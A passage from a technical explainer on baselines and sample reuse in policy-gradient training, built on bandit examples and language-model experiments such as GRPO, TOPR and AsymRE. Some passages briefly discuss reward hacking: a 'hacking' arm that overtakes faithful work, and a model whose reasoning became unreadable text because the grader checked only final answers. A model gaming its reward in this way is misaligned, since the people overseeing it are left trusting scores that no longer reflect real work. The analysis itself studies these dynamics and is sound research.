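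They also proved that the minimum-variance baseline can make this learner settle permanently on a suboptimal arm. When the arms start with equal probabilities, that baseline is 0.57, the average of the three rewards. The middle arm gives a reward of 0.7, so drawing it raises its probability. If the learner keeps drawing it, the baseline moves towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, because rare arms dominate the variance of this update. The reward of 0.7 therefore stays at least 0.13 above the baseline, and each draw adds at least 0.13η to the middle arm's logit. The combined probability of the other arms then falls exponentially, fast enough that the learner has a positive chance of never drawing them again.

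A baseline fixed between 0.7 and 1 prevents this. Drawing the best arm raises its logit and drawing any other arm lowers that arm's logit, so the best arm gains probability on every step. Chung and colleagues proved that the learner then converges to the best arm with probability 1, even though this baseline has a higher variance. To choose such a baseline, a developer would have to know the approximate rewards of the two best arms. The theorem does not cover the high baseline from the experiment, which is 1.07 at equal probabilities and so exceeds every reward. The evidence for that baseline comes from the simulated runs.

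A baseline can also be too high. For two arms with rewards 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues studied the effect of adding a constant ε to the minimum-variance baseline. When the worse arm has nearly all the probability, drawing it changes z by about η(1 + ε). If ε is below −1, this change is negative, and the learner can stay near the worse arm forever. If ε is between −1 and 1, the learner converges to the better arm. If ε is 1 or more, z still exceeds any given level at some point, but draws of the better arm no longer raise z, and the proof does not show that the policy stays near that arm.

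### Why the ordinary gradient does not get trapped forever

These results are for the sampled natural gradient, so they don't contradict the theorems that the ordinary sampled gradient finds the best arm with probability 1. Under the ordinary gradient, further draws of a common arm move its logit less and less, which is why the learner cannot keep drawing only that arm forever. The sampled natural gradient divides by π(a), which cancels this slowdown, so every further draw of the common arm moves its logit by at least a fixed amount.

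With two arms that pay 1 and 0, a baseline of −1, a learning rate of 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the chance that the learner draws the worse arm on every round forever is about 24% under the natural gradient and zero under the ordinary gradient. Chung and colleagues simulated the natural gradient with this baseline at three increasing learning rates, and 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs settled on the worse arm. They also proved that the ordinary gradient with two arms converges to the better arm under any bounded baseline, provided the learning rate declines at a suitable pace.

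A learner that eventually converges can still take too long. If the ordinary learner is stuck on an arm with reward r, and b is below r, the other arm's probability after t more draws is about 1/(2η(r − b)t), which is the previous section's formula for a stuck learner with the baseline subtracted from the reward. At a learning rate of 1, a learner stuck on the 0.7 arm has a 19% chance of staying there through a tenfold increase in rounds if b is 0, 51% if b is −1, and 82% if b is −5. Chung and colleagues saw the same tendency with their three arms. With equal starting probabilities and a learning rate of 0.5, some ordinary-gradient runs with the low baseline had not found the best arm when training ended, while all runs with the other baselines had. When the two worse arms started with a probability of 0.487 each, a few runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed.

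The policy's average reward V works as a baseline for a related reason. When one arm dominates, V is close to that arm's own reward, so drawing it again changes the policy very little. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that with V as the baseline, the sampled natural gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1 and has an expected shortfall of order 1/t. The variance of the update is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain the result. They conclude that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. For noisy rewards, however, the proof uses a learning rate proportional to the drawn arm's probability times the size of its true advantage. This cancels the division by π(a), so part of the reduction in aggressiveness comes from the learning rate. A real learner would not know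 the true advantage needed to set that rate.

Another remedy is to draw arms from a separate policy that gives each arm a minimum probability, and to correct the updates for the difference between the two policies. Chung and colleagues proved that this works with any bounded baseline if the minimum probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. This is easy to arrange with three arms, but a language model would have to give a minimum probability to every possible string, and almost all of them are nonsense.

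The evidence is less consistent outside bandits. Chung and colleagues placed a learner in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the adjacent rooms and 1 in the farthest room. With the natural gradient and a baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the learner got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Higher baselines kept the policy's entropy up and earned more reward. With the ordinary gradient, shifting the baseline by the same amounts made little difference, and when the shifts were scaled to the size of the advantages, the higher baseline reduced the reward.

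### Shifting the rewards of a language model

Adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as lowering the baseline by that constant. The constant does not affect RLOO or GRPO, because they subtract an average of the group's rewards, which rises by the same amount. When the raw reward multiplies the update directly, grades of 1 and 0 mean that only correct answers change the model. Subtracting 1 from both grades makes them 0 and −1, so only incorrect answers change it.

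Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, made this change in a set-up close to a true bandit. They trained small models on a single maths problem, with one answer per round and the raw reward as the signal. With grades of 1 and 0, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct solved a GSM8K problem about 10% of the time at first and every time after around 200 rounds. Its accuracy on the competition problems in the MATH test set rose from about 0.02 to 0.4. With grades of 0 and −1, neither LLaMA nor Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned its training problem. The training reward fluctuated near −1, and test accuracy fell in almost every run.

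One would not expect this from the three-armed results. Subtracting 1 from the grades sets the baseline to 1, the highest value that does not penalise correct answers. The unshifted grades are committal, but that is harmless here because incorrect answers earn 0, so the learner never reinforces them. In Chung and colleagues' bandit, the learner could get stuck on an arm that earned a positive reward but was not the best.

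In a larger experiment, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that training on mistakes alone can work well. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH. One version used only correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another used only incorrect answers, with a reward of −1. A third, Weighted-REINFORCE, used both, with +0.1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones.

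All three methods use the same policy gradient with different baselines. The chances of a correct and an incorrect answer sum to 1, so the exact gradient is the same for raising the first as for lowering the second. For grades of 1 and 0, training on correct answers alone corresponds to a baseline of 0, and training on mistakes alone to a baseline of 1. Weighted-REINFORCE corresponds to a baseline of 0.91 with a learning rate 1.1 times as large. The match is approximate in practice because Zhu and colleagues average over the length of each answer and clip the updates. The table gives their results in percent, including those on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

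| Training | Baseline | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 0 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | Group mean | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.91 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Mistakes only | 1 | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Training on mistakes alone raised pass@1 on MATH nearly as much as GRPO did and did not lower pass@256, while training on correct answers alone lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME figures are less reliable at large k because the competition has only 30 problems, and the difference between training on mistakes alone and GRPO at pass@256 is a single problem. The entropy measurements fit the bandit account better than any single score does. Entropy fell quickly during training on correct answers and stayed close to the original model's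 during training on mistakes.

The bandit with two equally probable good arms shows how this can happen. With a baseline of 0, each correct draw raises the drawn arm's logit by η relative to the other good arm's, and this random lead then grows. With a baseline of 1, only incorrect draws change the logits, and they raise both good arms' logits equally, so the tie survives. But if one good arm is already ahead, its lead grows at the same average rate under either baseline.

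### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments differ in almost everything except their rewards, learning rate and use of fresh samples. Both give a reward of −1 for an incorrect answer and 0 for a correct one, with a learning rate of 0.000001. Both train on freshly sampled answers, which avoids the additional problems that negative rewards cause with old samples.

| | Hu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
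|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Qwen3 4B |
| Training problems | 1 | 7,500 |
| Answers sampled per round | 1 | 8,192 |
| Success rate before training | About 0.1 on the training problem (LLaMA) | 0.63 on the MATH test set (Qwen2.5-Math) |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | None |

The KL penalty cannot explain the conflict, because it should have protected the models that failed. Noise is a more likely explanation. The average squared advantage is a rough measure of noise. For a success rate p, it equals p with a baseline of 0 and 1 − p with a baseline of 1. At p = 0.1, a baseline of 1 produces nine times as much noise as a baseline of 0, but at p = 0.63 it produces less (0.37 against 0.63). Zhu and colleagues also reduced the noise by averaging each update over many answers, while Hu and colleagues used one answer per update.

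The starting success rate also affects where probability moves after a mistake. When the learner lowers the logit of an incorrect answer, it raises each other answer's logit in proportion to that other answer's current probability. Suppose a prompt has a correct answer with probability 0.1, a common mistake with 0.8 and a rare mistake with 0.1. At a learning rate of 1, drawing the rare mistake reduces the correct answer's probability to 0.057, because the common mistake's logit rises by much more. If the correct answer starts at 0.8 and the common mistake at 0.1, the same draw raises the correct answer to 0.92. Zhu and colleagues describe this as redistribution guided by the model's prior beliefs, and they chose Qwen models for their strong priors. Their Qwen3-4B results are consistent with this description. The model already had a thinking mode that solved 94.5% of MATH problems at the first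 attempt. With that mode switched off, training on mistakes brought the model to 94.0%, while training on correct answers brought no improvement.

Over a long run, the skew from the two-armed example may also degrade ordinary language. Suppose a grammatical word has probability 0.99 and every answer turns out wrong. In 99 draws out of 100, the model writes that word, and its logit falls slightly relative to the alternatives. In the remaining draw, the model writes something else, and one large push raises the word's relative logit enough to make up for the losses. But there is a 61% chance that 50 draws will all produce the grammatical word, so that the large push never happens. This is an extrapolation from the bandit, but it would explain why Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on mistakes alone. Performance did not decline with Weighted-REINFORCE,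 which keeps a small reward for correct answers. Hu and colleagues' models almost never produced a correct answer under the shifted grades, so they would have been exposed to the problem from the beginning.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They followed Zhu and colleagues' method on three models and compared it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both correct and incorrect answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training on mistakes alone raised the reward less than DAPO did but matched it on pass@32. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward from training on mistakes alone fluctuated without steady progress, and the model ended up producing garbled characters. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training on only mistakes or only correct answers made the model worse at reasoning.

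The base model can therefore determine the outcome even without the single problem and single answer that Hu and colleagues used. But a strong prior is not enough, since the DeepSeek model got worse even though it had already learned long reasoning from a more capable model. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues varied the number of answers per update with the shifted grades, so how much of the failure comes from noise is unknown.

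Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Math on both correct and incorrect answers, multiplying the advantages of one group or the other by factors from 0.2 to 5. The course of training depended almost entirely on the ratio between the two groups' weights, and validation performance was best when correct answers had half the weight of incorrect ones. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, this weighting is equivalent to raising the baseline from 0.5 to 0.67.

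## Many updates on one small batch

The learners in the previous sections used each reward once and then drew new samples. In language model training, generating samples often takes more than 80% of the GPU hours used after pretraining, according to *When to Stop Reusing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A developer can save much of that time by making several updates on each stored batch of answers.

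Repeated updates cause two separate problems. The same sampling noise enters every update instead of averaging out, so the policy can overfit to it. The samples also become outdated, because the updates change the policy that produced them. A bandit with two arms and eight pulls shows both problems.

### Overfitting eight pulls

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. For a language model, these could be two methods of solving a problem, one of which gives a correct answer slightly more often. The learner starts with equal probability on each arm and pulls each one four times. The better arm has more successes in 48% of such batches, the worse arm in 26%, and the two tie in 26%.

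In a batch with four pulls of each arm, the worse arm might succeed three times and the better arm twice. The batch mean is then 5/8 = 0.625. With this mean as the baseline, each success has an advantage of 0.375 and each failure has an advantage of −0.625. The advantages add up to 0.5 for the worse arm and −0.5 for the better arm.

Let w be the probability of the worse arm, and u its logit minus the better arm's. If the learner multiplies each pull's advantage by the log-probability of the arm pulled and averages over the eight pulls, it is maximising

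(0.5 log w − 0.5 log(1 − w)) / 8 = u/16

since log w − log(1 − w) is u. The gradient is 1/16 for the worse arm's logit and −1/16 for the other. At a learning rate of 1, u therefore grows by 0.125 on every pass through the batch, however large w already is.

| Passes | Probability of the worse arm | Reward estimated on the batch | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.633 | 0.547 |
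| 4 | 0.62 | 0.656 | 0.538 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.720 | 0.512 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.748 | 0.501 |

The third column uses the success rates in the batch, 0.75 and 0.5, and the last column uses the true ones. A developer who watches only the stored batch sees steady improvement while the policy gets worse. Evaluating the policy on newly drawn answers would reveal the problem.

Reuse can still raise the average reward. Over all possible batches, the true reward averages 0.551 after one pass, and 0.561 if the learner continues until it has committed to whichever arm led in the batch, staying at even odds after a tie. But a learner that has committed to the worse arm will rarely pull the other one in its next batch, so it has little chance to correct the mistake. Forty updates, each on a new batch of the same kind, would leave the worse arm ahead in only about 3% of runs. Larger batches also help, but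 slowly, and with 64 pulls of each arm the worse arm still leads in about 11% of batches.

### Three losses on the same batch

How far the policy goes depends on the loss. The simplest loss drops the baseline and weights each log-probability by the reward itself. Only the five successes then count, and the learner maximises

(3 log w + 2 log(1 − w)) / 8

The gradient for the worse arm's logit is (3 − 5w)/8, which is zero at w = 0.6. The policy settles there because the worse arm earned three fifths of the reward in the batch. The unlucky batch lowers the true reward by only 0.01, to 0.54. With a mean baseline, the policy never settles because the gradient doesn't depend on w.

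PPO and GRPO use a third loss, which multiplies each advantage by the importance weight ρ, the ratio of the arm's current probability to its old one. Here the ratios are 2w for the worse arm and 2(1 − w) for the better one. Without clipping, the learner maximises

(0.5 × 2w − 0.5 × 2(1 − w)) / 8 = (2w − 1)/8

and u grows by w(1 − w)/2 per pass. This is the exact-gradient formula for two arms, 2w(1 − w) times the gap, with the batch's gap of 0.25 in favour of the worse arm in place of the true one. Importance weights thus give the correct gradient of the wrong reward estimate. The policy still goes to the worse arm, but it slows down on the way.

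Clipping is what stops it. For each pull with advantage A, PPO uses the smaller of two numbers,

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A pull with a positive advantage therefore has no gradient once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage has none once ρ falls below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2 and an even start, the worse arm's ratio reaches 1.2 and the better arm's reaches 0.8 at the same point, w = 0.6.

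Beyond that point, the worse arm's three successes and the better arm's two failures have no gradient. The other three pulls still do, and they all raise the better arm's probability, moving the policy back toward that point. With small steps, the worse arm's probability stays at 0.6. At a learning rate of 1, it jumps between about 0.56 and 0.63. The table compares this probability under each loss.

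| Loss | 1 pass | 4 passes | 16 passes | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted, no baseline | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean baseline | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Importance-weighted, no clipping | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Importance-weighted, clipped at 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.62 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

All four agree after the first pass because the policy still matches the proportions of the batch at that point, so all ratios are 1 and the baseline cancels. Any later differences come only from reusing the batch.

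Two of the losses stop near 0.6 by coincidence. If the worse arm had succeeded four times and the better arm once, the reward-weighted loss would settle at 0.8, while clipping would still stop at 0.6. Clipping limits how far the policy can move on any one batch, so it also limits the gain from a batch that ranks the arms correctly.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, separated the two parts of this loss in language model training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with answers from older versions of the model. Removing the importance weights but keeping the clipping made almost no difference, while plain REINFORCE, which has neither, collapsed. A much wider clipping range, which let the ratio go from 0.4 to 3, sped up training without making it less stable, except in a stress test where the model learned only from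 answers generated before training began.

### Why negative rewards on old samples have no limit

The mean-baseline version never settles because some of its advantages are negative. When log π(a) has a negative weight, the objective rises without limit as π(a) approaches zero, because log π(a) falls toward negative infinity. A term with a positive weight can't rise above zero, since log π(a) can't.

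This does no harm with fresh samples, because an answer that has become rare seldom turns up and so is seldom pushed down further. But a stored answer comes up on every pass, even if the current policy would almost never produce it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes how, with rewards of 1 and −1, repeated updates on old samples drive the logits of the mistakes towards minus infinity, and the model eventually degenerates.

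They also show what the baseline does in this setting. If all rewards are positive or zero, the loss with a baseline c is, up to a constant,

R̄ × KL(μ_R‖π) − c × KL(μ‖π)

where μ is the policy that produced the samples, R̄ is its average reward, and μ_R is μ with each probability multiplied by the reward and rescaled to sum to one. Minimising the first term brings the policy closer to μ_R. If c is positive, minimising the second moves it away from μ. In the eight-pull batch, the worse arm has probability 0.6 under μ_R and 0.5 under μ. With the batch mean as baseline, both terms have a weight of 0.625. The policy passes 0.6 and keeps going, because moving away from 0.5 always gains slightly more than moving away from 0.6 costs.

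Le Roux and colleagues saw the collapse in Llama 3 8B. They generated 16 answers to each GSM8K training problem, graded them 1 or −1, and trained the model on this dataset in a single pass. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first and then ruined it. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grader needed to find the result. PPO with a clip of 0.2 avoided the collapse but improved the model little, since most of the data soon fell outside the clipping range.

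### Tapering the mistakes or lowering the baseline

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the remedy from that work, treats successes and failures differently. An answer with a positive reward keeps its full weight however rare it has become. An answer with a negative reward gets the weight

min(π(answer)/μ(answer), 1)

so its push fades as the policy stops producing it. Le Roux and colleagues proved that this bounds the objective. They also proved that any fixed minimum weight on negative answers, however small, would make it unbounded again.

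In the eight-pull batch with the mean baseline, the better arm's two failures lose weight as its probability falls below ½, while its two successes keep theirs. The pushes balance when

0.5(1 − w) = (0.75 − 2.5(1 − w)) w

which gives w = 0.76 and a true reward of 0.524. TOPR therefore prevents the runaway but still overfits this batch, and by more than the reward-weighted loss does. It gives a stable way to learn from mistakes and doesn't correct sampling error.

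On GSM8K, TOPR kept improving where PPO stalled, and beat DPO, a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers. Training with TOPR on only the correct answers was stable but less accurate. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the base model's pass@1. Importance weights without the upper limit of 1 did equally well at first, but the gradients grew as the policy moved away from the data. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of mistakes to 60% and relaxed a separate limit on gradient size, training with the uncapped weights increased the model's share of invalid solutions from 12% to 31%.

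Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, keep the plain update and lower the baseline instead. Their method, AsymRE, uses no importance weights. They worked out where the exact version ends up if it keeps learning from a fixed policy μ with average reward V_μ. For a baseline b below V_μ, the final probability of arm a is

max(μ(a)(r(a) − b) − τ, 0) / (V_μ − b)

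where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. As long as b is below the reward of every arm, τ is zero and every arm survives. As b rises towards V_μ, more arms drop out. Once b reaches V_μ, usually only one is left, the arm with the largest μ(a)(r(a) − b), which need not be the best. Above V_μ, the starting policy also affects which arm wins.

The formula covers the eight-pull batch if its success rates stand in for the true rewards.

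| Baseline | Final probability of the worse arm |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 1 |

With a baseline of 1, the policy trains only on mistakes, and its starting probabilities determine which arm it ends up favoring. If the two arms start out equally likely, the policy moves toward the worse arm. The same stored batch would move it toward the better arm if the worse arm started with less than a third of the probability.

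In practice the learner eventually replaces μ with its current policy and starts again. Arnal and colleagues proved that if b is below the average reward of the first μ, each round raises the average reward or leaves it the same. If b is below some lower threshold, repeated rounds lead to the best arm. A very low baseline makes this slow because each round changes the policy very little.

A test of this used 100 arms with random rewards and started from a policy with an average reward of 0.54. In a single long round, higher baselines gave a higher reward, but at 0.54 the policy suddenly shrank to one arm. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps, runs with baselines at or above 0.54 stayed on an arm that was not the best. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just below the exact threshold, ended up worse than baselines of 0.5 or less.

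In their language model tests, the policy that generated answers was up to 250 steps old. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with grades of 1 and −1, and compared using the group mean as the baseline with using the group mean minus 0.1. All seven runs with the plain mean collapsed, and subtracting 0.1 made training more stable. Runs with higher baselines collapsed sooner. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

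A shift of this size would not stop the policy from overfitting the eight pulls. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift is 0.05, which lowers the baseline from 0.625 to 0.575. The worse arm's lead u would still grow by at least 0.075 per pass. Arnal and colleagues showed that the shift helps with stale samples, but they left repeated passes over the same samples to future work, so they did not test it against an unlucky batch.

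Yao and colleagues explain the shift differently. Subtracting β from the baseline adds β × log π(answer) to the objective for every stored answer, good or bad. The added term rewards imitating the old policy, and with many samples it becomes a KL penalty for moving away from that policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) similarly interprets AsymRE as supervised fine-tuning towards the policy that generated the data. On this interpretation, the lower baseline works because it keeps the policy close to answers the data cover.

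Le Roux and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the baseline. A baseline changes how much correct and incorrect answers count, and TOPR did best when correct answers made up about 10% to 20% of the effective total. If half the stored answers are correct, an effective share of 15% requires a baseline of 0.7 on their scale from −1 to 1, well above the mean of 0. The two results are compatible because TOPR tapers the updates from stored mistakes, which limits how far they can push the policy and lets the learner safely give them more weight.

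The lower baseline doesn't give better results on every benchmark. In one off-policy comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%. AsymRE scored higher on GSM8K and MATH500 but lower on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

### Stale samples without sampling error

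Stale samples can mislead a learner even when there are enough of them to remove all sampling error. Yao and colleagues give an example with three arms whose rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. The samples come from an old policy with an average reward of 0.58, which the learner uses as its baseline.

| Reward | Probability under the old policy | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.42 | +0.042 |
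| 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.22 | +0.132 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.174 |

The first update is the same as the exact gradient. With fresh samples, the advantage of the 0.8 arm would then shrink and the policy would eventually converge to the best arm, as in the hacking example. With samples from the old policy, the pushes never change. The 0.8 arm gains 0.09 on the best arm in every update, so the policy converges to the 0.8 arm.

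Without a baseline, the same stale samples give a better result. The policy settles at probabilities proportional to each arm's old probability times its reward. These products are 0.1 for the best arm and 0.48 for the 0.8 arm, so the best arm's odds against the 0.8 arm rise from 1/6 to 1/4.8. Each time the learner draws new samples from the updated policy and repeats the process, the odds rise by another factor of 1.25, and the best arm overtakes after nine rounds in total.

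Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, built a theory on this observation. Their algorithm, RE(S), makes S updates before it switches to samples from the current policy. It uses no baseline, and each update adds

η (π_old(a) r(a) − V_old π(a))

to the logit of arm a. For S = 1 the old policy and the current one are the same, and this is the exact gradient. For larger S, the updates move the policy towards the old policy reweighted by reward. The theory assumes positive rewards and one best arm. If the learning rate times the highest reward is below 4, RE(S) converges to the best arm for any fixed S. The shortfall eventually declines as 1/t in the number of updates, as it does for the exact gradient, and S affects only how long the learner takes to reach that stage.

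That early stage can be very long for the exact gradient, as in the plateaus near suboptimal arms described earlier. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that if the best of K arms starts with a small probability x, the length of this stage grows at least in proportion to x^(−(K−1)). Halving x makes it about four times as long with three arms, which agrees with the earlier estimate for a very rare hack, and about 512 times as long with ten arms. If S is of the order of 1/x, the total number of updates grows only in proportion to (1/x) log(1/x).

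They simulated bandits with 10 and 100 arms, where the best arm gave a reward of 1, the second-best 0.7 and the rest 0.3. The best arm's starting probability was 0.01 in the 10-armed bandit and 0.001 in the 100-armed one. With S = 1, the shortfall dropped quickly to 0.3, the gap between the two best arms, and stayed there for a long time. With S = 512, it fell steadily to nearly zero.

The same mechanism would remove the delay in the hacking example. If each round continues until the policy settles, the first round removes the failures, which earn nothing, and every round multiplies the odds of hacking against faithful work by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Hacking starts at a fifth of faithful work's probability and overtakes it after eight rounds, without the initial decline that delayed it under the exact gradient.

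These results assume unlimited samples, so the learner can't overfit to chance patterns in a batch. Even the finite-sample version of RE(S) draws new samples from the old policy for each of the S updates, so the samples are stale but the learner uses each only once. Wang, Chen and colleagues leave the effect of limited samples to future work.

A real batch could behave very differently. If the best arm has a probability of 0.001, most batches of 64 answers miss it. Suppose it appears once in a batch and earns a reward of 1, and the batch's mean reward is 0.5. Fitting that batch completely would raise the arm's probability to 1/32, about thirty times its previous value. A poor arm of the same rarity would get the same increase if its single answer succeeded by chance. Full reuse raises the probability of whatever rare successes the batch contains, and the theorem assumes that these always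 appear in the right proportions.

### New answers to an old prompt

Reusing a prompt for many updates is different from reusing the same answers. If the model generates new answers for each update, the chance features of one batch don't carry over to the next, and the learner gets more information about the same bandit.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single mathematics problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and drew eight answers per copy, for 1,024 new answers at each step. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Almost every problem they tried raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points or more, except for problems on which the model rarely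 earned any reward.

Within 100 steps, the model was answering the training problem correctly almost every time, but its accuracy on other problems kept rising. Training on one problem raised the average over six benchmarks by a further 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Training on another raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. A bandit with separate logits can't account for this, because it has no other problems for an update to affect.

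The model did eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on the first problem, or 1.4 million answers, its reasoning on that problem turned into unreadable text in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation. Its reasoning on test problems stayed readable and accurate. The checker graded only the final answer, so training did not penalize the unreadable text.

Some of the improvement has little to do with the particular problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that for some problems, the improvement may come mainly from the model learning the expected answer format. Rewarding only higher entropy, without grading the answers, raised MATH500 accuracy by 27 points. Training on one problem may therefore mostly bring out abilities the model already has. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one specially designed problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry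 and biology as well as mathematics.

### Reusing answers in language model training

Miao and colleagues tested the reuse of answers by comparing GRPO with one update per batch to GRPO with a fixed number of updates on the same batch. They used six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics, online shopping, household tasks in a text-based simulation, and answering questions with a search engine. With reuse, the models learned much faster at first, but then their performance fell sharply. Without reuse, performance improved steadily. Miao and colleagues say this is why most large training systems have gone back to using each answer once.

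During the collapse, the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every token, changed suddenly, while the earlier layers stayed stable. Miao and colleagues trace this to tokens that were very unlikely under the old policy. If a token's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.01, its ratio is 10,000. If the answer was wrong, clipping doesn't limit that ratio, because for negative advantages it only removes the gradient when the ratio is too low. Clipping also doesn't limit the ratio for the worse arm's single failure in the eight-pull batch, but that ratio can't exceed 2, and its gradient pushes the policy in the right direction.

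Their remedy is to monitor the size of the last layer's gradient and, when it jumps, discard the update and move on to a new batch. In their tests, this matched or beat using each batch once, and in the best case it cut the number of generated answers by a factor of 2.93 and the time by a factor of 2.14. Some reuse is therefore worthwhile if training on the batch stops in time, but the tests don't measure how much of the collapse comes from overfitting the batch. That would require comparing the reward estimated from the stored answers with the reward on new ones, as in the table for the eight pulls.

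Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested staleness on a similar scale. They generated a large set of answers and used it for 1,024 updates before generating more, instead of the typical four. Each update used a different part of the set, so the answers became stale but were never reused. With the usual clipping range, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving early because more and more tokens fell outside that range. With a range from 0 to 5, the model learned quickly but later collapsed.

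Incorrect answers were again the cause. Before a collapse, tokens in answers with negative advantages became far less likely than under the old policy. GRPO's ratio for each token does not account for how unlikely the preceding text has become, so the model kept learning from the later parts of answers that it would no longer begin. Excluding only the tokens whose probability had plummeted did not help, but excluding the tokens after them did.

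Tian and colleagues therefore drop an entire incorrect answer once the ratio of any of its tokens falls below a very small threshold. Combined with the wide clipping range, this matched or exceeded the average accuracy of standard GRPO on four of five models and made training 1.53 times faster on average. Much of the speedup comes from generating answers in four large stages instead of switching between generation and training 1,024 times.

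Another way to reuse samples is to mix those from several recent policies. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared this with running PPO for more passes over the latest batch, with the same total number of updates. Both methods learned equally fast at first, but training with extra passes became unstable as their number grew, while mixing in older samples stayed stable and led to better final performance. Most of the gain came from keeping four batches. The paper measured learning by an agent's steps in an environment, so the results may not carry over to language models. One possible reason for the advantage of older samples can be seen in the bandit, where using four batches of eight pulls instead of one raises the chance that the better arm has more successes from 48% to about 65%.

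## Objectives that keep several arms in use

Every learner so far was trained to raise the average reward V, and a policy that maximises V never picks an arm when a better one is available. With rewards of 1 and 0.999, V is 0.999 + 0.001π, where π is the probability of the better arm, so the maximum is at π = 1. If the two rewards are equal, V is the same however the policy divides its probability between the arms. A developer who wants a model to keep several good answers in use therefore has to change the objective or the update rule.

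### "Wedding" and "party"

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) illustrates the first case with a model that completes the phrase "We had a". The reward is 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". The model starts with equal probabilities for the two words and adds each advantage to the logit of the word it chose. The baseline starts at 0 and is set to the latest reward after every episode.

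| Episode | Word chosen | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards | Baseline afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | +1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 3 | party | 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 4 | wedding | +0.5 | 0.88 | 1 |

After the first episode, the logit for "wedding" rises by 0.5 relative to the logit for "party" every time the learner switches words. When the learner switches to "wedding", the baseline is low, so the update raises the logit for "wedding". When it switches to "party", the baseline is high, so the update lowers the logit for "party". Repeating a word changes nothing. Both words always keep some probability, so the learner never stops switching, and the difference between the logits grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

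Turner and Einhorn object that one kind of reward event can produce any amount of updating, when a developer may want a fixed amount. They add that the update lowers the probability of actions that earn less than the current average, which discourages exploration. If "We had a party at Chuck-E-Cheese" earned a reward of 2, the learner might never produce that sentence, because it would already have learned to avoid "party".

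### An error measured against the arm's own estimate

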